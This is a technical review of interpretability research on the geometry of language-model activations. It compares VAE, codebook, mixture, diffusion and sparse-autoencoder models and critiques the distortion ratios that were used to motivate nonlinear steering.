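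In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied emotions rather than dates. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate six emotions from 0 to 10. They also recorded the model's activations while it read the story without being asked for ratings. Distances between the emotions in a low-dimensional map of the ratings correlated at 0.92 with distances in a map of the activations. The map of the ratings also closely matched human judgements of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

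Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the same researchers, describes emotions as lying along a curved structure. The evidence for curvature is weaker than the evidence for low dimension, because the post's maps of emotions come from UMAP, a nonlinear method that preserves neighbourhoods but can bend or straighten the data. Linear probes predicted the emotion ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding a difference-of-means vector at a single layer steered the emotions. Steering one emotion also changed others, and their distance from it on the map partly predicted how much they changed ($r = 0.65$).

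### Why ordered concepts might bend

In 2025, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley published a theory that, according to Gupta and colleagues, formally defines a representation manifold and relates its geometry in activation space to the structure of the underlying concept. Gupta and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues, which found that statistical regularities in the training text can produce similar geometry.

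A small calculation shows how text statistics could do this. Suppose the inner product of two weekday vectors depends only on how many days apart they are, and is larger for nearby days because they occur in more similar contexts. Suppose it is 1 for the same day, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for days one, two and three apart. The principal components are sines and cosines around the week. Once we subtract the mean, the first two account for 72% of the variance, and plotting them gives seven evenly spaced points on a circle. If all pairs of different days had the same inner product, all six components would account for equal shares of the variance.

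Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 along an open sequence such as years. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the two leading components are approximately $\cos(\pi x)$ and $\cos(2\pi x)$. Since $\cos(2\pi x) = 2\cos^2(\pi x) - 1$, the points lie on a parabola. This fits the U-shape that Tiblias and colleagues cite from earlier work on the years of the twentieth century. So a circle or a bend can appear whenever similarity falls with distance, whether or not the network uses the positions between the data points.

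### Simpler explanations

Sceptics can accept that these shapes exist and still doubt that researchers need curved models. The number helix, like the weekday circle, lies in a small linear subspace, which for the helix has at most nine dimensions. The curve adds information only about which points in that subspace the network uses. This information helped with addition, but nine principal components did better than the helix on three of the six tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried.

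A more serious objection is that separate clusters can look like a continuous surface. Engels and colleagues had interpreted the weekday circle as partly continuous, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the vector towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of equal size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

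In excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors for one weekday scattered around their average by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. When they removed the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. A VAE trained on the raw vectors could fit a continuous surface through the points between days, even though those points reflect context rather than intermediate days.

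Weekdays favour this objection because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Sarfati and colleagues trained classifiers for the mean of a normal distribution, which varies continuously, and found that the classifiers changed smoothly with the mean. They could estimate the classifier for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. For such quantities, a continuous curve is a better description than a set of clusters.

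### From dates to behavioural traits

The evidence for curvature is strongest for concepts whose values have a known order. Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, for example, so a researcher can place an activation vector between the vectors for those two days and check the model's answer. Power-seeking has no agreed scale of this kind. Prompts with and without the trait give only two groups of vectors and one direction between them, so any bend in a curve joining the groups depends on the fitting method or on other differences between the prompts.

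Prompts graded by degree of power-seeking would help test for curvature, but a bend in the data would not be enough. A parabola like the one for years appears for any graded attribute whose values become smoothly less similar as they get further apart. Experiments would also have to show that moving activations along the bend changes behaviour in a way that moving them in a straight line does not. The closest existing evidence concerns emotions, where straight directions were enough both to predict the model's ratings and to change them. The circles and helices therefore give little support to the distortion ratios that Raval and colleagues report for behavioural attributes.

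## Discrete, mixture and diffusion models of activations, 2025 to early 2026

A plain VAE describes activation vectors with a single smooth surface. That model is wrong if a concept is a set of clusters, as Gupta and colleagues argue for weekdays, or if different kinds of text occupy separate regions. Several groups have instead fitted latent-variable models that describe activations with a list of points, thousands of flat patches, or a distribution without low-dimensional coordinates. Most are trained on activations from general text rather than from prompts about one concept. VAEs that use language models as their encoder and decoder are a separate topic, because their latent space represents sentences, not activation vectors.

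### A codebook of points

In a vector-quantised VAE, the latent variable is one entry from a list of $K$ learned vectors, the codebook. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, fitted a version that spans two layers, CLVQ-VAE. It takes an activation vector $x$ from layer 8 and predicts the vector $y$ at layer 12:

1. The encoder mixes $x$ with a learned transformation of it, $z_e = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b)$. LN rescales the result to a standard size, and $\alpha$ cannot exceed 0.5, so at least half of the original vector remains.
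2. The model finds the five codebook vectors $e_j$ nearest to $z_e$ and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z_e - e_j\rVert^2/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ is 1.
3. A transformer decoder with six layers turns the chosen vectors into a prediction $\hat y$.

The loss is $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert z_e - e\rVert^2$, where $e$ is the chosen codebook vector. The second term changes only the encoder, pulling its output $z_e$ towards $e$. Each codebook vector is a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

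Garg and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on movie reviews, toxic comments and news articles, and LLaMA-2-7b without fine-tuning. To test whether the codebook entries matter, they took the entry for the most important word in each sentence and removed its direction from the vector that summarises the sentence. They then measured how accurately a classifier trained on the unmodified vectors labelled the modified ones. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, accuracy fell to 0.08, compared with 0.63 with cluster centres and 0.87 with a sparse autoencoder that had 4,096 features.

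This result has three limitations. A codebook trained on layer 8 alone lowered accuracy to 0.09, close to the 0.08 reached with two layers, so adding the second layer helped little. For RoBERTa on toxic comments, cluster centres lowered accuracy further than CLVQ-VAE did (to 0.56 against 0.65). Finally, an accuracy of 0.08 on a two-way choice does not mean the information is gone, because a classifier with no information would be right about half the time if the classes are balanced. Removing the direction reversed most of the classifier's answers, so the edited vectors still separated good reviews from bad ones.

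A codebook provides little information about the shape of the activation space. It could place one entry at each weekday, but it would also divide a continuous curve into separate points, so a good fit is not evidence of clusters. It gives only the straight-line distance between two entries, not the distance along a curve. With 400 entries, the model's usage was equivalent to using about 199 of them equally often. The decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before quantisation, so accurate predictions do not show that the codebook entries carry the information.

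The sampling probabilities in step 2 depend on the setting $\tau$, so they are not a direct measure of uncertainty. If the two nearest entries have squared distances of 10 and 12, the model picks the nearer one 88% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 73% at $\tau = 2$ (ignoring the other three). Garg and colleagues write that starting from a random codebook gives inconsistent results across seeds, and they prefer a start based on clustering. But in all five of their comparisons with RoBERTa and LLaMA-2-7b, the reported spread is smaller for the random start.

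### Flat patches

The mixture of factor analysers keeps continuous coordinates but uses them only within small regions. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a flat sheet around it:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Psi).$$

This is probabilistic PCA with many centres, except that the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ allows each entry of the vector its own noise level. With weights $\pi_k$ for the regions, the density is

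$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_kW_k^\top + \Psi\right).$$

The mixture's density has an exact formula, unlike a VAE's, so Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, maximised it by gradient descent without an encoder network or a lower bound. They trained twelve mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 ten-dimensional patches per mixture. For each mixture, they used 100 million activation vectors computed on text from the Pile, a large text collection.

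Enough flat patches can approximate a curved surface. On a circle of radius 1 with the days of the week spaced evenly around it, seven straight segments joining neighboring days stay within 0.10 of the circle, and fourteen equal segments stay within 0.025. A mixture of flat patches can therefore follow a bend without a nonlinear decoder, but it does not specify how the patches join. Lengths are well defined within a patch, but measuring a path from one patch to another requires an extra rule.

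Shafran and colleagues link each centre to its nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. One neighbourhood covers emotions, with separate patches for happiness and surprise. A language model judged whether each of 670 patches shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. It found that 61% of the patches shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a complex concept often spans several patches. But dividing a flat region into patches would also put related patches next to each other, so the neighbourhoods are not evidence of curvature. Many patches are narrower than a concept, such as one that covers just the word "National" in different contexts.

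They also tested whether a vector's position within its patch matters, using a benchmark that requires a method to find and change the part of an activation vector that holds a given variable. When the variable was a city's continent, the mixture scored 85.7% in Gemma and sparse autoencoders scored 71.7%. Using only the centres worked as well as using the full mixture. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres lowered the score from 80% to 39%, so some variables depend on where a vector lies within its patch. On the same multiple-choice task in Llama, PCA scored 74.3% and the mixture scored 70.5%.

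To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved activation vectors in a straight line towards a centre. In Gemma, this had roughly twice the median score of steering with sparse autoencoder features, though prompting the model did better than both. The result supports using absolute locations as targets, but because the path is straight, it doesn't test whether following the patches would help.

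The mixture expresses uncertainty in two ways. First, each patch gets a probability of having produced a given vector, its responsibility:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j, C_j)}, \qquad C_k = W_kW_k^\top+\Psi.$$

When activations have thousands of entries, the probability that a given patch produced an activation, called the patch's responsibility, is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If one patch's log-density is higher than another's by just 0.01 on each of 4,096 entries, the total difference is about 41, and at equal weights the second patch gets a responsibility of about $10^{-18}$. A responsibility this close to 0 or 1 does not mean that a second training run would learn the same patches.

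Second, for a vector in patch $k$, the latent coordinates follow a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k), \qquad \text{covariance } (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a single coordinate shifts each of 100 entries by one unit, and the noise variance is 1. The covariance is then $1/101$, so the vector determines the coordinate to within about 0.1. The formula treats $W_k$ and $\Psi$ as known, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty and gives the same answer whether the patch was fitted to ten vectors or ten million.

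### A diffusion model of one billion vectors

A diffusion model learns a distribution by learning to remove noise, so it needs no assumption about patches or latent dimensions. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained one on a billion activation vectors from web text. The vectors came from the middle layers of a Llama model with one billion parameters (Llama1B) and another with eight billion (Llama8B). In training, they standardise each vector $z_0$, mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and have a network predict the difference between the two:

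$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat u_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2.$$

To generate a new vector, the program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves towards $t=0$ in small steps along the predicted direction. The latent variable is thus the starting noise vector, which has as many entries as the activation vector.

For Llama1B, the largest diffusion model had 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model it describes. Training loss fell smoothly with the amount of computation $C$, in floating-point operations:

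$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

Every 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the diffusion model's loss and its floor of 0.52. As the loss fell, results improved on both steering and a test of how well single units separate concepts. The test used 113 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an athlete plays baseball, and scored the best unit for each by the probability that it ranks a positive example above a negative one. The best units in the diffusion model averaged 0.84, compared with 0.79 for Llama1B's own neurons and 0.70 for features of a sparse autoencoder.

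Luo and colleagues describe the generated vectors as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, based mainly on the Fréchet distance. For Llama1B, the distance from real vectors was 0.53 for generated vectors and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real vectors. However, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. It is zero between a ring of radius 1 and a round Gaussian blob with the same center and variance 0.5 along each axis, so a low distance doesn't show that the model has learned a concept's shape. A test on the language model's predictions is more informative. When Luo and colleagues mixed real Llama8B vectors half and half with noise, restored them with the diffusion model and put them back into the language model, its loss rose by 0.05. Substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.20.

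They use the same procedure to repair steered activations. After adding a steering vector, they mix the steered activation with noise at $t = 0.5$ and remove the noise in 20 steps, which moves the activation towards the learned distribution while keeping much of the edit. On 500 sparse autoencoder features, the repaired activations gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. The repair also helped with three character traits in the instruction-tuned Llama8B, although the diffusion model had learned only from the base version. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than an average activation vector.

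A plain Gaussian model would also pull extreme vectors back, so this is not yet evidence that the learned distribution is curved. Suppose the standardised entries are independent Gaussians and steering has pushed one of them to 6 standard deviations. Mixing with noise brings it to 3 on average, and exact denoising scales that by $\sqrt 2$ to 4.2, so this flat model removes almost a third of the deviation. Only improvement beyond this Gaussian correction can be attributed to the diffusion model's extra flexibility.

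Luo and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a high loss might flag unusual activation vectors, just as diffusion loss is used to measure how typical an image is. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the best prediction at $t = 0.5$ is zero, and the expected loss per entry is 1 plus the entry's squared value. A typical vector then scores about 2 per entry. The average of all vectors scores only 1, even though it is highly untypical, since in thousands of dimensions practically no sample lies near it. A detector would therefore have to flag unusually low losses as well as high ones. Even then, it would measure only how rare a vector is in web text, and one network's loss does not show whether a second network, trained from a different starting point, would give a rare vector a similar loss.

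### Sparse autoencoders with a variational encoder

A sparse autoencoder uses different dictionary vectors for different inputs, whereas a plain VAE tends to use the same latent coordinates for every input. The cause is the noise in the VAE's latent space. If a coordinate carries no information about some activation vectors, the encoder outputs pure noise for it, and the decoder can block that noise only by ignoring the coordinate for all vectors. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, fix this with a small change, in a model they call VAEase. They multiply each latent coordinate by a factor that depends on the encoder's standard deviation:

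$$\tilde z_j = (1 - s_j)\,z_j.$$

An unused coordinate has $s_j \approx 1$ and reaches the decoder as zero, while a coordinate in use has $s_j \approx 0$ and passes through almost unchanged.

For data on several manifolds, Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder noise goes to zero, the best solution uses exactly as many coordinates on each manifold as that manifold has dimensions. On 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model, VAEase used an average of 22.5 coordinates per vector, with a reconstruction error of 39.5. The plain VAE used 87.9 coordinates and had a higher error of 48.0, while a sparse autoencoder with 30 active features had an error of 45.1. These results describe dimension but not curvature, because a linear decoder maps each set of active coordinates to a flat piece. They suggest that a plain VAE is a poor choice when the data mix many kinds of text.

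Other variational sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number $k$ of active features. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this design on a one-layer language model, training most versions from 13 seeds. In public implementations, the encoder's variance defaults to 1 and the model does not sample. The KL term of the VAE loss then reduces to $\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the vector of encoder means, so the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a penalty on large activations.

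With a learned variance and real sampling, the explained share of the variance fell from 90% to 33%. Removing the KL term recovered only 3.9% of that drop, so sampling caused nearly all of it. The model adds noise before it keeps the $k$ largest values. The median gap between the smallest value it keeps and the largest it drops is 0.0001, far smaller than the noise, which has a standard deviation of at least 0.05. When Baker and Li ran one trained model twice on the same token, the two runs shared only 11% of their combined features, barely above the 7% expected by chance. This disagreement comes from noise injected into a single model, so it doesn't show which features the data leave undetermined.

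### Retraining sparse autoencoders from different seeds

The closest large-scale evidence on model uncertainty comes from training ordinary sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and kept the data in the same order. They matched features one to one between two runs to maximize total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

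Two training runs shared 42% of their features for dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Some of the features that appeared in only one run still had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

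In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 91 runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most four. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test ignored the encoder.

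The amount of disagreement also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. The main runs keep the 64 largest activations for each token. Replacing this rule with a penalty on the sum of the activations, at similar sparsity, raised the stable share to 81% and lowered the unstable share to 0.3%, but it reduced the explained variance from 89% to 83%.

More data did not remove the disagreement, as the unstable share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion training tokens. The remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from a lack of identifiability, or from training runs ending in different local optima, which is Paulo and Belrose's explanation.

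Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the runs often learn the same subspace but different directions within it. Suppose one dictionary describes a plane with three vectors 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees. Both can build every point in the plane from positive multiples of their vectors, but each vector's closest counterpart has a similarity of 0.5, so the test counts all three as unstable. In a synthetic dataset where 20 true features share a plane, features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while features outside it almost always reappeared.

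In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. The subspace they span has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so a random subspace of that size would already capture 60% of the variance. The match between runs exceeds that baseline and is almost as close as a run's match with itself. Removing the unstable features damaged the language model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

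When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared. This suggests that agreement between seeds reflects something in the trained language model. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so retraining the autoencoders with different seeds revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

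For VAEs, these results favour comparing complete retrainings, because an ensemble with a shared encoder would hide a rotation like the one in the plane. But every run in the seed studies used the same tokens, so the spread between runs does not include uncertainty about the choice of text.

### How the models compare

Unlike geometry-aware autoencoders, these models are not trained to make latent distances accurate. The table lists the distances a researcher can compute after training.

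| Model | Density of activation vectors | Distances | Map from vector to latent variable | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | lower bound | curve lengths under the pullback metric | encoder network | spread of codes; epistemic only with several decoders |
| CLVQ-VAE | none | chords between codebook vectors | encoder, then nearby codebook entries | sampling probabilities that depend on the temperature |
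| Mixture of factor analysers | exact formula | lengths within a patch, no rule between patches | exact formula | patch probabilities and coordinate spread for one fixed fit |
| Diffusion model | no simple formula; loss is a rough guide | no low-dimensional distance | reversed sampling, giving a full-size noise vector | none from a single model |
| VAEase | none | straight lines within each set of active coordinates | encoder network | which coordinates are active |
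| Sparse autoencoder | none | angles between dictionary vectors | encoder network | disagreement between seeds |

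## VAE ensembles fitted to language model activations, March 2026

In March 2026, Raval and colleagues applied pullback metrics and ensembles of VAEs to language model activations, one concept at a time. Their paper mainly proposes a nonlinear steering method and uses the geometry measurement to motivate it. They found substantial distortion that differed between concepts, and concluded that a globally linear geometry describes activation spaces poorly. This may be right, but the measurement does not establish it, because a perfectly flat surface can produce the same result.

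### From prompts to a distortion ratio

The datasets cover eight concepts. Self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility use two-choice questions. Humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness use open questions with two written responses, one neutral and one that shows the trait as strongly as possible. The language model that writes these responses also scores them from 0 to 100. The filter keeps neutral responses that score from 5 to 20 and expressive ones that score from 90 to 100, so the data contain no responses with scores between 20 and 90. The two responses can also differ in other ways. In one humour example, the neutral answer about chocolate mousse is a single sentence, while the funny one has several sentences and many exclamation marks.

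Each question produces more than one activation vector, so there are fewer independent questions than vectors. Six of the concepts have exactly two training rows per question. For power-seeking and corrigibility, the paper lists 2,067 questions and 8,268 rows, or four per question, although the accompanying description implies two.

The measurement itself has five steps:

1. Run the language model on the dataset for one concept and store the activation vectors from one layer (layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct).
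2. Train $M$ complete VAEs on these vectors, each with its own encoder and random starting weights. Training uses a KL warm-up for the weight $\beta$ and clips large gradients.
3. At each point $z$ in latent space, compute the pullback metric of every decoder and take the average.
4. Choose two activation vectors at random, use the encoder's means as their latent codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, and find the path of least energy between the codes.
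5. Divide the length of this path by the straight-line distance between the codes.

With $J_m$ for the Jacobian of decoder $m$, the metric and the distortion ratio are

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J_m(z)^\top J_m(z) + \varepsilon I, \qquad \rho(z_i,z_j) = \frac{d_{\mathrm{geo}}(z_i,z_j)}{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert}.$$

The small term $\varepsilon I$ gives every latent direction some length, even one that the decoders ignore. Raval and colleagues averaged $\rho$ over 500 random pairs for four concepts. They interpret a ratio near 1 as locally Euclidean geometry and a ratio far above 1 as "significant geometric distortion".

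The March 2026 work cites the ensemble method of Syrota and colleagues, in which all decoders share one encoder, but trains its VAEs independently.

The paper's main text and appendix give different formulas for the metric. The formula above is from the appendix, and it is unclear which one produced the published ratios. The appendix gives no values for the number of VAEs, the latent dimension, $\varepsilon$, the final $\beta$ or the number of points on a path, and it reports no reconstruction error or comparison with a linear model. An undated summary on the website of Thoughtworks, where one of the authors works, repeats the definition of the ratio without these settings and says code and datasets will be released "very soon". The paper's list of planned releases includes the steering code, the datasets and the fitted steering models, but not the VAEs.

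Some of these omissions affect what the ratio means. If the VAEs reconstruct only 30% of the variance in the activations, for example, the fitted surface doesn't describe the other 70%. The choice of $\beta$ matters even more because it changes the ratio directly.

The objections below are based on the appendix's definitions, not on a published critique. The numbers in their examples are illustrative and were not measured on the two language models.

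### A flat surface with a ratio of 5

The distortion ratio divides a length in activation space by a length in latent space. These lengths have different units, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning. For example, the decoder $f(z) = 5z$ traces a straight line and has a ratio of 5 for every pair of codes, while $f(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ traces a circle of radius 1 and has a ratio of 1 along every path.

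The first case is a scaled isometry, the term *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses for a map that multiplies all distances by the same constant. Such a map changes size but not shape, so it cannot introduce curvature.

A trained VAE has no reason to produce a scale factor of 1. The KL term pulls the latent codes towards a standard Gaussian, with a spread of about 1 in every coordinate the model uses, so the decoder has to stretch them to match the spread of the activations. For a linear VAE with one latent coordinate, one can work out the stretch exactly. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the activations along the direction the VAE uses, and let $w$ be the decoder's slope. If the encoder is the best one for that slope, the loss depends on $w$ only through $u = w^2 + \beta/2$:

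$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{u} + \ln u\right) + \text{constant}.$$

This is smallest at $u = \lambda$, so the distortion ratio for every pair is

$$\rho = w = \sqrt{\lambda - \beta/2},$$

provided that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta/2$. With a small $\beta$, the ratio is simply the standard deviation of the activations.

| Variance $\lambda$ | Weight $\beta$ | Distortion ratio |
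|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 26 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 26 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 104 (all activations doubled) | 2 | 10.1 |

The surface is a straight line in every row. The ratio ranges from 1 to 10 because of the KL weight and the scale of the activations, which are unrelated to curvature. Comparing ratios between Llama and Phi is therefore of little use unless the activations at the two layers have the same scale.

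### Two groups on one straight line

Even if the scale factor is unknown, one could examine how $\rho$ varies between pairs. A constant stretch gives every pair the same ratio, so variation might seem to indicate curvature.

But the ratio can also vary on a flat surface. For example, a linear decoder can stretch one of two latent coordinates by a factor of 3 and leave the other unchanged. The ratio is then 3 for pairs that differ only in the first coordinate, 1 for pairs that differ only in the second, and between 1 and 3 for all other pairs.

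The two groups in contrastive data add a second source of variation. Suppose that all activations lie on a straight line, half of them around $-5$ and half around $+5$, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 26, as in the first row of the table. A flexible decoder can turn the standard Gaussian into this distribution by mapping a narrow range of codes across the gap between the groups. The centres of the groups then have codes $-0.67$ and $+0.67$, so a latent distance of 1.35 covers an activation distance of 10, and the ratio of activation distance to latent distance is 7.4. Between $-6$ and $-4$, both in the first group, the latent distance is 1.21 and the activation distance is 2, so the ratio is 1.7.

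A real VAE matches the Gaussian only approximately, so its numbers would be less extreme, but the effect should be in the same direction. In a balanced dataset, about half of all random pairs contain one point from each group, and a wide gap between the groups raises the ratio for those pairs. A concept whose positive and negative prompts are far apart in activation space could therefore appear more "distorted" than one whose prompts are close together, even if neither is curved.

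### An arbitrary denominator

Straight-line distances in latent space are generally not identifiable, so a second VAE that fits the data equally well can give the ratio a different denominator. Hauberg's swirl changes these distances by rotating each code by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. For a flat sheet whose decoder stretches both latent coordinates by 5, the codes $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ are 0.5 apart and decode to points 2.5 apart, so their ratio is 5. After the swirl, the codes are 0.84 apart but the decoded points have not moved, so the ratio falls to 2.97.

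The swirl is an extreme case, but straight-line latent distances also varied more than geodesic distances in the retraining experiments of Syrota and colleagues. Dividing geodesic distance by straight-line distance carries that variation into the ratio.

Averaging over 500 pairs does not remove the problem, because all the pairs share the same latent space. If one training run spreads the codes 20% further apart, every ratio falls by 17%.

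### Averaging metrics from different coordinate systems

The third problem is specific to training complete VAEs independently. The appendix's formula averages the decoders' metrics at the same code $z$, but different VAEs can assign that code to different activation vectors.

Suppose that two VAEs have learned the same flat sheet. The first decodes $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(3z_1, z_2)$. The second uses latent coordinates that differ by a quarter-turn, so it decodes $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(-3z_2, z_1)$. Both produce the same distribution of activations. Their metrics and the average of the two are

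$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(G_1 + G_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The averaged metric matches neither VAE's metric. In the first VAE, a unit step has length 3 along one axis and length 1 along the other. Under the averaged metric, both steps have length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, which is 25% too short for the first step and more than twice the correct length for the second step.

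The endpoints do not match either. A prompt whose activation is $(3, 0)$ has the code $(1, 0)$ in the first VAE, but the second VAE decodes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, an unrelated point. Each of the $M$ VAEs has its own encoder, so each prompt has $M$ different codes, and the appendix does not specify which encoder supplies the endpoints.

A VAE's coordinates are only partly random. The encoder gives each latent coordinate an independent spread, which works best when the long and short directions of the surface line up with the latent axes. This discourages most rotations, but not quarter-turns, which only swap the axes. Neither the architecture nor the random starting weights favour a particular order of the axes. If the surface has ten directions with different spreads, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, so two independent VAEs will almost never have the same one. In a large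 ensemble, the average therefore gives every axis roughly the same length, whatever the shape of the surface.

In the quarter-turn example, the averaged metric is at least flat. If the mismatch between the coordinates is itself curved, averaging can create curvature that neither VAE contains. For instance, let one decoder output each code unchanged, and let the other first undo Hauberg's swirl. Both trace the same flat plane, and both decode the codes $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to the same two points, at a distance of 1. In terms of the distance $r$ from the origin, the averaged metric assigns the shortest path between them the length

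$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi^2}{4}\,r^2\cos^2(\pi r)}\;dr \approx 1.19.$$

Under the averaged metric, the circle of codes at $r = 1$ still has circumference 6.28, but its radius is 1.19, and a circle of that radius in a flat plane would have circumference 7.45. The averaged surface therefore bulges, even though the two VAEs make identical predictions about the activations.

The general reason is that the averaged metric is the ordinary pullback metric of a decoder that concatenates the outputs of all $M$ decoders and divides by $\sqrt M$. Its geodesics are shortest paths on a surface in $(M \times D)$-dimensional space. This surface is an exact copy of the one in activation space if the decoders agree and use the same latent coordinates, but not if they use different coordinates.

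### Disagreement that looks like curvature

Sharing an encoder solves the coordinate problem, but disagreement between decoders still adds length to curves. The extra length helps keep geodesics close to the data, but it misleads researchers who interpret it as evidence about the shape of the surface.

Small errors can add a lot of length because an activation vector has so many entries. Suppose the true path between two prompts is a straight line of length 1, and all decoders reproduce its two ends correctly. Between the ends, each decoder's slope is off by about 0.05 on average in each of 2,048 entries (the size of an activation vector in Llama-3.2-1B), with positive and negative errors that cancel by the end of the path. The squared errors add up to $2{,}048 \times 0.05^2 = 5.12$, so the path's length under the averaged metric is about $\sqrt{1 + 5.12} = 2.47$, even though no entry is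 far from its true value.

If the errors of ten decoders are independent, most of them cancel in the mean of the outputs. The length under the mean decoder is $\sqrt{1 + 0.512} = 1.23$. Comparing the two lengths therefore shows roughly how much length comes from errors that differ between decoders. Errors that all ten decoders share remain in both lengths.

Errors of this kind are likely to be largest where the data don't constrain the decoders. Contrastive datasets have such a region by design, between the neutral and the expressive responses. The amount of data may also matter. There are 2,067 questions about power-seeking and 4,889 about sadness. If having fewer questions increases the decoders' uncertainty, power-seeking would look more curved than sadness even if the two surfaces had the same shape.

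When VAEs are trained independently, mismatched coordinates add to the apparent disagreement. In the quarter-turn example, the diagonal entries of the averaged metric sum to 10, and 5 of that comes from the mismatch alone.

### What the differences between concepts may still show

Raval and colleagues could best answer the objections by arguing that the case for nonlinear steering depends less on the absolute size of $\rho$ than on how it differs between concepts. Within one layer of one language model, all activation vectors have the same units. The VAEs share an architecture, and the KL term pulls every set of codes towards the same Gaussian. If the ratio is consistently higher for one concept than for another, the activations presumably differ in some way, so part of the result survives the objections.

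The difference could come from curvature, but also from a larger spread of activations, a wider gap between the two groups, or less certain decoders. Some of these could still matter for steering. If the two groups are far apart, for instance, a straight intervention has to cross a long stretch of activation space that no prompt reaches. The ratio could then predict where a nonlinear method helps, even though it does not measure curvature.

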